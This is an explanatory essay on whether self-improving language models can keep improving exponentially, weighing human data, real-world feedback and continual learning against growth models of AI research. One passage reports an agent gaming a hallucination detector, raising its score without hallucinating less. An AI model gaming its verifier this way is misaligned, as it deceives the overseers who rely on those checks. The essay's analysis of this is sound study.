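# Can self-improving language models keep improving exponentially? Human data, real-world feedback and continual learning as limits

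## What the question asks

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system helps to make a more capable system, which then helps to make an even more capable one. The idea is about sixty years old, and for most of that time nobody knew how to build the machines it concerned. It now describes, at least loosely, some of the ordinary work at companies that make large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported in *When AI builds itself* that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase. Around the start of December 2026, Anthropic announced that it would wait two weeks before using any new advanced model to build successors, to limit how fast the process can run. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a wait of 60 to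 90 days, according to *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea.

Whether such a process can sustain exponential improvement is a harder question than whether it happens at all. Exponential growth means growth by the same percentage in every period. If a measure of ability starts at 100 and rises by 10 a year, it grows by 10 per cent in the first year but by only 1 per cent a year once it reaches 1,000. The models would keep improving, but not exponentially. Sceptics expect this kind of growth, or worse, mostly because of the way language models learn.

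### How developers make a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Developers start with random weights and run the model on text that people have written. At each position, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. Training lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, as a guest on the Limitless Podcast, described the training data as "trillions of tokens of human thought".

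The result is a base model, which has been trained only to predict the next token. It has learned grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning, because all of these help with prediction. But it only continues documents, so if it is given a question, it may well continue with five more questions.

Developers next train the model on good answers that people wrote, and then have people compare pairs of the model's own answers. A second model learns to predict which answers people will prefer, and further training makes the first model more likely to give answers with high predicted scores. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), begins its case for automating the process with two weaknesses of this method. Expert judgement is expensive and hard to scale up, and once a model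 comes near the level of its judges, their verdicts may no longer carry much information about how to improve it.

The newest kind of training, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the human judge with a program on tasks with checkable answers. The model attempts a mathematics or programming problem, the program checks the answer or runs tests on the code, and training makes the kind of text that led to a success more likely. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits this method with the jump in ability that many users noticed in early 2025, especially in coding and mathematics. He is sceptical about recursive self-improvement, and part of his argument is that writing code is a checkable task, so progress there need not carry over to tasks that a program can't check.

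A checking program like this is a verifier, which is anything that decides whether an output is good. Proof checkers, laboratory experiments, customers and language models acting as judges are all verifiers. Some are much more trustworthy than others. Gradient Flow's *Self-Improvement Without the Science Fiction*, a newsletter article for people who build AI applications, describes an experiment in which a system's score rose because the agent had learned to avoid setting off the hallucination detector without hallucinating any less.

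People contribute to every stage of training. They wrote the text, judged the answers, and still choose most of the problems and write most of the checks. A model's human prior is what it gets from people in these ways.

After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Developers turn the model into an agent by placing it inside a program that runs the commands it writes. The program adds the result of each command to the text in front of the model, and the model writes the next command, until the job is done or the budget runs out. The software around the model (instructions, tools, stored notes, rules for dividing work among several copies) is called the harness. An agent can save notes in a file and read them the next day, but its weights don't change unless somebody trains it again.

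### Three loops that share a name

A self-improvement loop is any process in which a model's output is used to improve that model or its successor. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and complained that the field's vocabulary ("self-refine", "self-reward", "self-play", "self-evolve") conflates very different ambitions. They sort the work by what the system improves and by how much of the loop still involves a person. Three cases matter most here.

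In one kind of self-improvement, a model trains on its own outputs. Yang and colleagues count this as self-improvement only if the loop runs without continuing human correction and each round builds on the results of the one before. Outside parts such as a verifier or a teacher model are allowed if they work automatically. In the mildest case, the model only selects training data from what people have already written. For FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages for training, a Llama model from Meta rated pages for educational value, and a classifier trained on those ratings filtered out the pages that scored low. Yang and colleagues report that the smaller collection raised scores by 12 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and by 24 per cent on ARC, a set of science questions. In a stronger case, the model acts in an environment, for instance by running code, and learns from what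 happens. In the most extreme case, it writes new training material with no outside input.

An agent can also rewrite its harness (the tools, notes and code around the model) without changing the model itself. It may reword its instructions, add a memory of past failures or change the order of its steps, then test the change and keep it if the results improve. Gradient Flow cites an experiment in which such changes raised a model's pass rate from 40 to 62 per cent, a large gain for little money. The article adds that a better harness helps a model use what it knows but cannot give it abilities it lacks.

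The laboratory loop is the largest. Models write code, run experiments and look for faults for the staff building the next model, which then takes over more of this work. Anthropic says that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it has to choose the goals. The loop also includes researchers, computing clusters, new data and the money that pays for them.

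Some projects fall between these cases. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a system called A-Evolve-Training, which was given the task of improving a language model with 30 billion parameters (weights). Over four rounds, it tried different training techniques and used the results of each round to adjust its approach in the next. The model's benchmark scores rose modestly. This is a small, incomplete version of the laboratory loop, which would be complete only if the improved model then took over the job of improving.

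### What people mean by "recursive"

The question goes back to an argument that the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965 and published in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

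The step from better machines to an intelligence explosion assumes that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The philosopher David Chalmers called this assumption the proportionality thesis. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that the explosion may not come even after AI has automated all AI research, because new ideas may get harder to find or some other input may run short. They tentatively trace the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who used it in the 2000s for a "seed AI", a program that would understand and modify its own workings.

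People have since applied the phrase to much weaker things. In a note for METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two economists who worked on that paper sort the current uses. Some people, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, use the phrase for any feedback from a model's abilities to the improvement of models. Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote Anthropic's report, reserve it for full autonomy, where a system designs and develops its own successor. According to *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), Clark has also distinguished this "maximalist" sense from a "prosaic" one, in which the laboratories' productivity starts to compound.

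Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but speaks for himself in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, drew a similar distinction in November 2026. He uses "weak recursion" for cases where a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron to make more iron, for example, and railways carried the materials for more railways. Strong recursion requires the technology to plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own, which, as far as Ball knows, no technology has ever done. He was responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In the passage he quotes, METR put Anthropic's rate of improvement on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate. Ball suspects that human researchers very often specify these tasks, working towards objectives that human managers set. In that case, the finding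 is evidence of weak recursion.

These differences matter because evidence for one sense is easily mistaken for evidence for another. Claude writing most of Anthropic's code shows feedback, but it does not show that this feedback is speeding up progress, or that it would keep doing so. A fully autonomous laboratory could also slow down every year, while a laboratory where people still chose every goal could get steadily faster. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replace the disputed phrase in their technical argument with "self-sustaining acceleration", which means progress that speeds up while outside inputs, such as researchers and computing power for training, stay fixed.

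### Why the loop might fade

Different sceptics have supplied different parts of the argument against sustained exponential improvement. Put together, it runs like this:

1. A language model gets its competence from human data and from goals that people chose. Data that it generates for itself add nothing new.
2. New information must therefore come from the world, and the systems have few connections to the world, most of them slow.
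3. What a system learns at work, it does not retain.
4. Sustained exponential growth needs a supply of new information and ideas that keeps pace with the rising difficulty of finding the next improvement.

Hence the loop fades. Each round adds proportionately less than the one before.

Salvaggio illustrates the first premise by comparing a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, where each pass amplifies what is already there until only noise remains. He argues that adding more agents does not obviously help, since they are instances of the same training and recursion needs diverse input. Ball's question about who specifies the tasks is relevant to the other half of the premise, although Ball expects weak recursion to bring rapid progress.

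On the second limit, real-world feedback, Live Science quotes Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London. He thinks no system can recursively improve itself unless it can also improve its training and hardware and test the result exhaustively in real-world settings. A chip factory takes years to build and a clinical trial takes months or years to run, and faster software does not shorten either by much.

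Patel gave an influential statement of the third premise in a June 2025 essay subtitled "Continual learning is a huge bottleneck" (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). Continual learning means acquiring lasting knowledge and skill from new experience without losing old abilities. Patel had spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his own production work, and he concluded that it is hard to get normal, humanlike labour out of the models. He blamed capabilities the models lacked, and thought that managers' caution explained little. His forecasts have since changed a lot. By November 2026, Salvaggio reports, Patel expected AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of months.

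The premises are not equally important to the argument. The first alone implies that a loop with no outside input will plateau. Adding the second implies that the loop grows as fast as new information arrives, which might be reasonably fast. The third makes that information less useful, because the loop has to receive the same lesson repeatedly. Only the fourth implies that progress will diminish over time. A sceptic could drop the first three, grant the loop a rich supply of new information, and still reach the conclusion if the difficulty of further improvement rises faster than the supply.

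### Why it might compound

People who expect compounding improvement think the loop runs through a whole laboratory, which supplies what a model learning only from its own outputs would lack. The laboratory's staff write new tasks and tests, so the next model need not learn from the unfiltered output of the last. Its computing clusters provide fairly quick real-world feedback, because a failed training run gives the laboratory a fact that may not be in any existing text. The laboratory also retrains its models. An agent may forget what it learned, but the code it wrote and the results it logged remain, and they can go into the next model's training or tools.

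The reply to the fourth premise is that AI need only raise research productivity enough with each generation to outpace the growing difficulty, which doesn't require it to become a great inventor. Anthropic argues that "eureka" moments like the Transformer, the design underlying current language models, come years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which is the sort of work Claude now does well. If Claude never learns to judge which problems are worth pursuing, people would spend most of their time on that judgement, which Anthropic puts at a single-digit percentage of the work. Claude would do the rest, and each researcher would steer far more research than before. Anthropic calls this the conservative reading of its evidence and holds that it still implies "compounding acceleration". Clark similarly observes in Import AI's *Automating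 AI Research* (2026) that AI can already automate coding, a major component of AI research and development, and that this speeds up everyone who works on it.

The two sides are thus partly talking about different loops. Someone can accept the first three premises about a model on its own and deny that they limit a company with thousands of processors and a research staff. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. If it includes the staff, the loop can run only as fast as they can direct it and check its results. Otherwise, the model must find a substitute for their judgement, and any substitute is a verifier that somebody has to be able to trust.

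## When feedback is strong enough to sustain growth

Each improvement to AI gives researchers a better tool for finding the next one, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas. Progress speeds up if the first effect is larger and slows down if the second is. Cunningham and colleagues analyze this balance by applying economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation to AI training methods.

The quantity that grows in this model is algorithmic efficiency, *A*, the inverse of the training compute (the computing power used in a training run) needed to reach a given capability. When a new method halves the compute needed to train an equally good model, *A* doubles. On one simple measure, the training needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2 at predicting text, *A* rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

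The speed of improvement depends on the amount of research labour, *L*, and on the efficiency already achieved:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^φ

The exponents λ and φ are elasticities, meaning that each is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay the same. If φ is 0.5, a 1 per cent rise in *A* makes *A* improve 0.5 per cent faster in absolute terms. But *A* is also 1 per cent bigger, so its percentage growth rate falls by about 0.5 per cent. With other inputs fixed, φ must therefore be at least 1 to keep the percentage growth rate from falling as *A* rises.

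In this model φ is the only route by which efficiency affects its own growth. Richer models have several routes, and their sum is the total elasticity, *E*. With labour and compute fixed, the growth rate is proportional to A^(E − 1), which means that each doubling takes 2^(1 − E) times as long as the one before. That multiplier is 1.41 when *E* is 0.5, exactly 1 when *E* is 1, and 0.71 when *E* is 1.5. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the paths separate quickly:

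| Total elasticity | First three doublings | Tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17 and 24 months | 23 years | 75 years |
| 1 | 12, 12 and 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5 and 6 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |

In the bottom row, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into 12 ÷ (1 − 0.707), or about 41 months. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this extreme, where capabilities reach infinity in finite time, which no physical process can do. According to Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper on the mathematics of such growth, the generation time (the time it takes to go once round the loop) would first have to shrink rapidly towards zero. If every new model takes at least a few weeks to train and test, the curve never becomes vertical, though it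 can still rise faster than an exponential.

### Two questions about exponential growth

With inputs fixed, growth is exponential only if the elasticity is exactly 1, and there is no reason why it should be. Economists call this a knife-edge condition. A small deviation makes little difference at first. At an elasticity of 0.95, the doubling time would lengthen only from 12 months to 17 while efficiency grew a thousandfold. But at 0.5, the slowdown would be obvious within a few years.

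Algorithmic progress has looked roughly exponential for years, probably because its inputs were also growing exponentially rather than because of the knife-edge. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that the leading laboratories doubled or tripled their staff each year between 2023 and 2025. Economists have also found elasticities well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has taken more and more research effort. Dean Ball reports in *Iron Makes Iron* that some sceptics of METR's assessment of Anthropic made a similar argument, that the company's capabilities may be growing quickly but its spending on compute seems to be growing even faster.

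Whether self-improvement can sustain exponential progress depends partly on whether laboratories keep adding people and chips. If they stopped, progress would keep its pace only if the total elasticity were at least 1. If people and chips keep multiplying, an elasticity well below 1 is enough, but progress then also depends on how long that growth can continue and whether someone funds it.

AI might help to pay for the research that improves it. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economic loop alongside the technological one, in which better AI raises output and higher output finances further research. This can push growth past the threshold when the technological loop alone would fall short. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the economic loop can run through a single company's revenue as well as through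 a whole economy. They note that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, although most of the laboratories' spending still comes from investors. But if each step costs several times as much as the last, the laboratories eventually "run out of GDP" because their costs outgrow the economy.

### The loop through AI capabilities

In Jones's model people do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues add a chain in which better algorithms make more capable models, more capable models increase the effective amount of research, and more research improves the algorithms. Let *v* be the response of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency, *u* the response of research effort to capabilities, and λ the response of the speed of improvement to research effort. All three are elasticities. Elasticities along a chain multiply, and separate routes add, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration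 becomes

φ + λ × u × v > 1

Subtracting φ from both sides and dividing by 1 − φ (which works as long as φ is below 1) gives a more useful form:

λ/(1 − φ) × u × v > 1

The first factor is the return to research, which is how much extra efficiency a laboratory eventually gets from 1 per cent more effort, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Multiplying all three factors together gives the strength of the loop.

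An older test is a special case of this one. Tom Davidson, quoted in a comment on the LessWrong post *the ai explosion might never happen*, defines *r* as the number of times output doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Software progress runs away if *r* is above 1. This corresponds to a laboratory where AI does all the research and the amount of AI labour rises in proportion to software efficiency, so *u* × *v* equals 1 and the outcome depends only on the return to research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* makes the same assumption about labour, holds compute for experiments constant, and treats the initial speed-up from full automation separately from the returns that follow. The separation is useful because a laboratory could work much faster from the day AI took over its research and then steadily slow down.

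A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up growth considerably. Suppose its strength is 0.5 and new chips bring a 1 per cent gain in efficiency. The first trip round the loop adds another 0.5 per cent, the next adds 0.25 per cent, and the total approaches 2 per cent. Growing inputs would then produce twice as much growth as they would without feedback. A doubling of pace, such as METR reported at Anthropic, is therefore compatible with a loop that would fade if the laboratory stopped expanding.

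### Putting numbers on the factors

To estimate the product, Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI computes for each model from many benchmarks. They define capability as *e* raised to the power of the ECI score, so each additional ECI point multiplies capability by the same factor. A different scale would change *u* and *v* in opposite directions and leave their product unchanged.

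On this scale *v* is about 6.5, estimated by regressing ECI on the logarithm of training compute. This means that a tenfold increase in compute has come with a gain of about 15 points. The calculation assumes that doubling efficiency improves a model as much as doubling compute.

They calculate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. This works because when efficiency grows steadily while effort also grows, the added effort must be just offsetting the added difficulty. A 2024 estimate had efficiency tripling each year, and the available figures for staff and chips suggest effort was roughly tripling too. The return is then ln 3 ÷ ln 3, or 1.

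With these values, the condition is 1 × u × 6.5 > 1, so *u* must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. One extra ECI point therefore has to raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent. Gaining a point through better algorithms takes about 15 per cent more efficiency, and keeping up the pace then takes about 15 per cent more effort. If the extra point supplies that effort, the pace stays constant.

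The estimate of how much each point actually adds to engineers' productivity is much cruder. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, and one found that it slowed them down. In a later Anthropic survey, reported with Claude Mythos Preview, engineers said that using Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. At 15 per cent a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

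Several things suggest that 9 per cent is too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their own speed-up. Even an accurate figure would cover only people's work, and research also needs chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far one can replace the other, but did not settle the question. The calculation also combines a survey about one model with the ECI score of another. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which by the same method would give 2 to 4 per cent per ECI point.

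But the 15 per cent threshold is just as uncertain. It depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list vary widely. If effort triples each year in every case, they imply quite different thresholds:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (text-prediction training, largest scale) | 0.83 | 18% |
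| 3-fold (text-prediction training; their choice) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages of training) | 2.10 | 7% |

In the last row, 9 per cent would be enough. That threshold is probably too low, because the tenfold estimate dates from 2026, when research effort was very likely growing more than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort had also grown tenfold a year, the threshold would be back at 15 per cent.

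Cunningham and colleagues expect *u* to rise. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which produced nothing useful for research. An average over 16 points can obscure a similar change. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. In a note for METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say the most uncertain link is the effect of capabilities on algorithmic progress. They do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

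### Growth spurts

Passing the threshold once does not guarantee staying above it, because elasticities change as a system grows. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a training process made of two necessary parts, where AI can improve only the second. If the compute costs of the two parts add up, overall efficiency follows

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose a job has two parts that each cost 50 units, and AI makes only the second cheaper. Halving the cost of the second part cuts the total from 100 to 75, which raises overall efficiency by 33 per cent. Another halving brings the total to 62.5, a gain of 20 per cent, and the next yields 11 per cent. Even if the second part became free, the first would still cost 50, so efficiency could only double. This is Amdahl's law. The elasticity of overall efficiency with respect to efficiency in the second part equals that part's share of the total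 cost, which falls from a half to a third, a fifth and a ninth. A feedback loop that runs through the second part weakens in the same proportion, even if AI keeps getting better at that part.

A low limit on possible improvement has a similar effect. If the low-level code that runs on the chips already uses half of their theoretical capacity, better code can at most double that use. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where testing an idea takes little compute, such as in making models run faster, and less with the basic design of models, where a fair test may require a large training run.

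Limited compute can also end a spurt. A study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large training runs than for small ones. In the extreme case, a better algorithm helps only when the training run also grows, and a laboratory with a fixed number of chips would eventually gain nothing from new ideas. Another possible explanation for the finding is that researchers looked for methods suited to large runs because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they might look for methods that suit small runs, as university groups already do. Nobody has tested which explanation is right, since no leading laboratory has spent years with a fixed supply.

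### Narrow and broad acceleration

The loop also needs only certain abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. Their condition for algorithmic progress to accelerate includes only the narrow ones. A model could therefore keep getting better at making training cheaper while its judgement about medicine or management improved slowly.

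Broad capabilities accelerate only if they keep benefiting from the better algorithms. Their condition therefore adds to the total elasticity the percentage change in their response to efficiency when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. Suppose that the total elasticity is 1.2, so the algorithms are accelerating, but that each 1 per cent gain in efficiency lowers this response by 0.3 per cent. The sum is 0.9, which is below 1, so broad capabilities would keep improving, but more and more slowly, even as the algorithms accelerated.

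Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* summarises a scenario that people who expect rapid progress often describe: AI first learns to automate its own research, then uses that ability to develop an algorithm that learns as efficiently as people do, and then acquires other skills with little human data. The article casts doubt on the middle step, arguing that it will probably require a new approach. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term, but say a narrow system optimising for benchmark scores might find an algorithm that keeps learning after training, which would quickly broaden progress.

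### Burtsev's ratio

Another 2026 paper arrives at nearly the same threshold by a different route. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats the loop like an epidemic, where the question is whether each case causes more than one new case. His reproduction number is

R = χa/σ

Here *a* is the gain in research productivity that a more capable AI could bring, and χ (chi) is the fraction of this gain that reaches the next system after review, testing and training. The rate at which further progress gets harder is σ (sigma). Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next when *R* is above 1, and die away when *R* is below 1. If we take Burtsev's measure of capability to be the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, σ equals 1 − φ and *R* equals the three-factor product.

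Burtsev's version separates the speed of progress from the strength of the loop, *R*. More money and staff speed up progress, but in his basic model they use up easy ideas faster to the same degree, so *R* doesn't change. A laboratory can therefore improve its models very fast even with a weak loop. Progress can also look ordinary for some time after a laboratory crosses the threshold of *R* = 1, because an *R* slightly above 1 amplifies slowly at first.

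He also includes the delay before an improvement becomes available for research. An extra gain can grow by at most a factor of *R* per delay, however much a laboratory spends. If *R* is 1.5 and the delay is six months, the limit is 2.25-fold a year. Amodei proposed a waiting period of up to 90 days. If its full length were added to the delay, the limit would fall to about 1.7-fold a year, but the threshold would not change.

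Burtsev ran the model with four strengths of feedback and a fixed limit on what current methods can achieve. As capability approaches the limit, σ rises without bound, and *R* eventually falls below 1 in every run. He placed artificial general intelligence (AGI) halfway to the limit and superintelligence at 80 per cent. Without feedback, AGI arrived after 24 years and superintelligence after 96. Feedback that never reached the threshold brought superintelligence forward by about 22 years. With the strongest feedback, AGI arrived after 4.5 years and superintelligence less than six months later. No data yet determine *a*, χ or σ, and Burtsev chose values to show different kinds of behaviour, so these dates are not forecasts. A scientific breakthrough could also raise the limit and start a new spurt of growth.

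In another set of runs, he found that several laboratories that were each below the threshold could jointly exceed it if they learned enough from one another. An estimate of loop strength for Anthropic alone could therefore leave out feedback that passes through its competitors and back.

### Naam's estimate and the curves behind it

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, thinks the loop is much weaker than the comparison of 9 with 15 per cent suggests. In a September 2026 essay, he estimated that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If he means the same product of factors, its present strength is between 0.1 and 0.2, compared with about 0.6 using Cunningham and colleagues' figures. He still expects very rapid progress, and he notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

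Naam's case in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* rests on diminishing returns at every step. He reports that OpenAI's researchers each used 124 times as many tokens as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If the number of experiments grows as a power of the number of tokens, the exponent is about 0.1. Doubling the experiments would then take about 1,000 times as many tokens, compared with four times as many at an exponent of 0.5. Naam argues that running many agents in parallel brings even poorer returns on hard problems, with gains that grow only logarithmically or flatten altogether. If each doubling of software efficiency requires a fixed percentage more research, logarithmic returns to the number of AI researchers can't sustain the self-improvement loop.

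Nathan Lambert makes a similar argument, without the curves, in *Lossy self-improvement*. He expects models to become central to AI development, but he thinks friction will reduce the gains and that using more agents will lead to more repetition. METR's researchers found something comparable when they used agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements quickly, but their progress roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars.

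Other modellers assume far better returns. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. In their illustrative model, as Naam describes it, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers. Naam says a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues goes further, assuming that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. The results depend heavily on the exponent applied to research labour. Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, expects each automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person. That would multiply output by about seven with an exponent of 0.5, but by only about one and a half with an exponent of 0.1.

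Naam's data only weakly support a precise number. The number of experiments may have been limited more by a shortage of chips than by a shortage of good ideas, and it does not measure whether the experiments got better. Scores on a test with a maximum must level off near the top even if the agents' underlying ability keeps growing. His extrapolation to a billion agents also depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A power law with an exponent of 0.1 and a logarithmic curve that matches it at 1 and 100 agents stay within 3 per cent of each other between those points, but at a billion agents the power law predicts more than twice as much. The data also come from adding copies of existing models, whereas the loop would also replace those models with better ones, which might cooperate more effectively.

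Naam calls his calibration tentative and wants to revise it as data come in. He argued that progress showed no sign of speeding up, but two months later METR reported that the pace at Anthropic had doubled. This finding does not refute his estimate of loop strength, because a faster pace can have other causes, but it does remove one reason for believing the estimate.

### Where the three limits would act

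Neither Cunningham and colleagues nor Burtsev builds their models around human data, real-world feedback and continual learning as rival limits, so matching each limit to a factor in their models requires interpretation.

A shortage of human data would mainly lower *v*, the response of capabilities to efficiency, because more efficient training helps less when there is nothing new to train on. The effect would probably be larger for broad capabilities, because a laboratory can generate programming tasks more easily than experience of running a hospital. Specialists disagree about whether the shortage is real. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite treats most algorithmic progress as getting more out of the same data, while another author argues that most of it consists of better data.

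Scarce real-world feedback would lower *u*, which measures how strongly research effort responds to capabilities. A better model may propose twice as many good experiments, but much of the benefit is lost if the laboratory can't run more of them. In Burtsev's terms, this is a lower χ, and slow experiments also lengthen the delay.

A lack of continual learning would also lower *u* if stronger agents discover more on the job but the next system inherits little of it. It might lower *v* for broad capabilities too, since much of a worker's value comes from what they have learned on the job. The sceptics' fourth premise, that ideas become harder to find, would affect the return to research, λ/(1 − φ).

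A limit lowers an elasticity only if it reduces a better model's percentage advantage over a weaker one. If forgetting halves every model's output, the better model keeps the same percentage lead, so the loop runs more slowly but the elasticity doesn't change. The three limits can make growth fade only if they reduce the output of stronger models by a larger percentage than that of weaker ones.

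## Whether a model can learn anything new from its own output

The sceptics' first premise is that the data a model generates for itself add nothing to what it learned from people. If so, a laboratory that runs short of human data can't make up the difference by having its models write more, and better training methods will yield smaller and smaller gains in capability. The data-processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, seems to prove the sceptics right.

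### What the data-processing inequality forbids

The theorem concerns mutual information, written I(X; Y), which is the average amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. It is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and a witness who is right 90 per cent of the time reports the result. The report carries about 0.53 bits of information about the toss. Other people can translate the report, summarise it or write a thousand essays about it, but all these texts together can't carry more than that, because their writers know about the toss only through the report. A second witness whose mistakes are independent of the first's would raise the total to about 0.74 bits.

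In symbols, if Z depends on X only through Y (written X → Y → Z), then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

For a language model, X is a fact about the world, Y is the text that people wrote, and Z is anything produced by processing that text, including synthetic data and later models trained on that data. If the text contains no information about how a drug trial will turn out, training more generations of models will not reveal the result.

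The inequality no longer limits Z to what the original text contains once Z has another source of information about the world, such as a failed program, a user's complaint or a new dataset. Even without one, a later model can surpass an earlier one by learning more from the same text, because the limit is everything the text contains and the first model learned only part of it. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a Stanford doctoral thesis, reports that a model starting from a fixed amount of human text generated synthetic data that improved its own pretraining (the stage in which it learns to predict text), without copying from a separate, already trained assistant. Yang also turned small specialised collections into larger and more varied synthetic ones, from which a model learned the material better.

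### What computation can add

Under the inequality, anything that follows from known facts counts as already known, so a mathematician who has read the axioms would learn nothing from the proofs.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, distinguish the information that data contain from the information that a learner with limited resources can extract. In their example, a file has 1,024 entries, one of which is marked, so it contains 10 bits of information about the mark's location. A program that reads half the file has a 50% chance of finding the mark, which gives it all 10 bits. Otherwise it has ruled out half the entries, which gives it 1 bit. The program therefore gains 5.5 bits on average, and this average rises to 10 as it reads the rest, although the file never changes.

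The same gap makes synthetic data potentially useful. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, without any human games. It started with only the rules and a fairly simple learning algorithm, and became a large network that played better than any person. Classical information theory implies that it learned almost nothing, since the rules and the algorithm already determined the result.

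Finzi and colleagues propose a different measure, epiplexity, for the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. They illustrate it with Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. An observer with unlimited computing power could just apply the rules, but one with limited power would do better to learn the patterns that emerge, such as "gliders", which travel across the grid and aren't specified in the rules. Epiplexity is the amount of information in the model that gives the shortest total description of the data within a given computing limit. Computation can increase this quantity, so generating data can give a learner something new to learn. Finzi and colleagues add that the extra structure may be irrelevant to any particular task.

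Filtering training data can also improve a model, even though it only removes information. Yang and colleagues describe DCLM, in which a model filtered web pages for training. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered pages scored 64 per cent on the MMLU exam, using 40 per cent less computing power than the previous best method.

The data-processing inequality is a weak objection in mathematics and programming, because most useful answers there follow from what people have already written down. It is a stronger objection when the answer depends on facts that nobody has recorded. In either case, the inequality can't be used to tell which of a model's outputs are worth learning from.

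### Why copying is not improvement

Zenil and colleagues' main argument doesn't rely on the inequality. Suppose developers train a new model to predict everything that the old one writes. Training still minimises the average of −log *p*, but over the old model's output instead of human text. If *Q* is the old model's distribution of outputs and *R* is the new model's, this average equals

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

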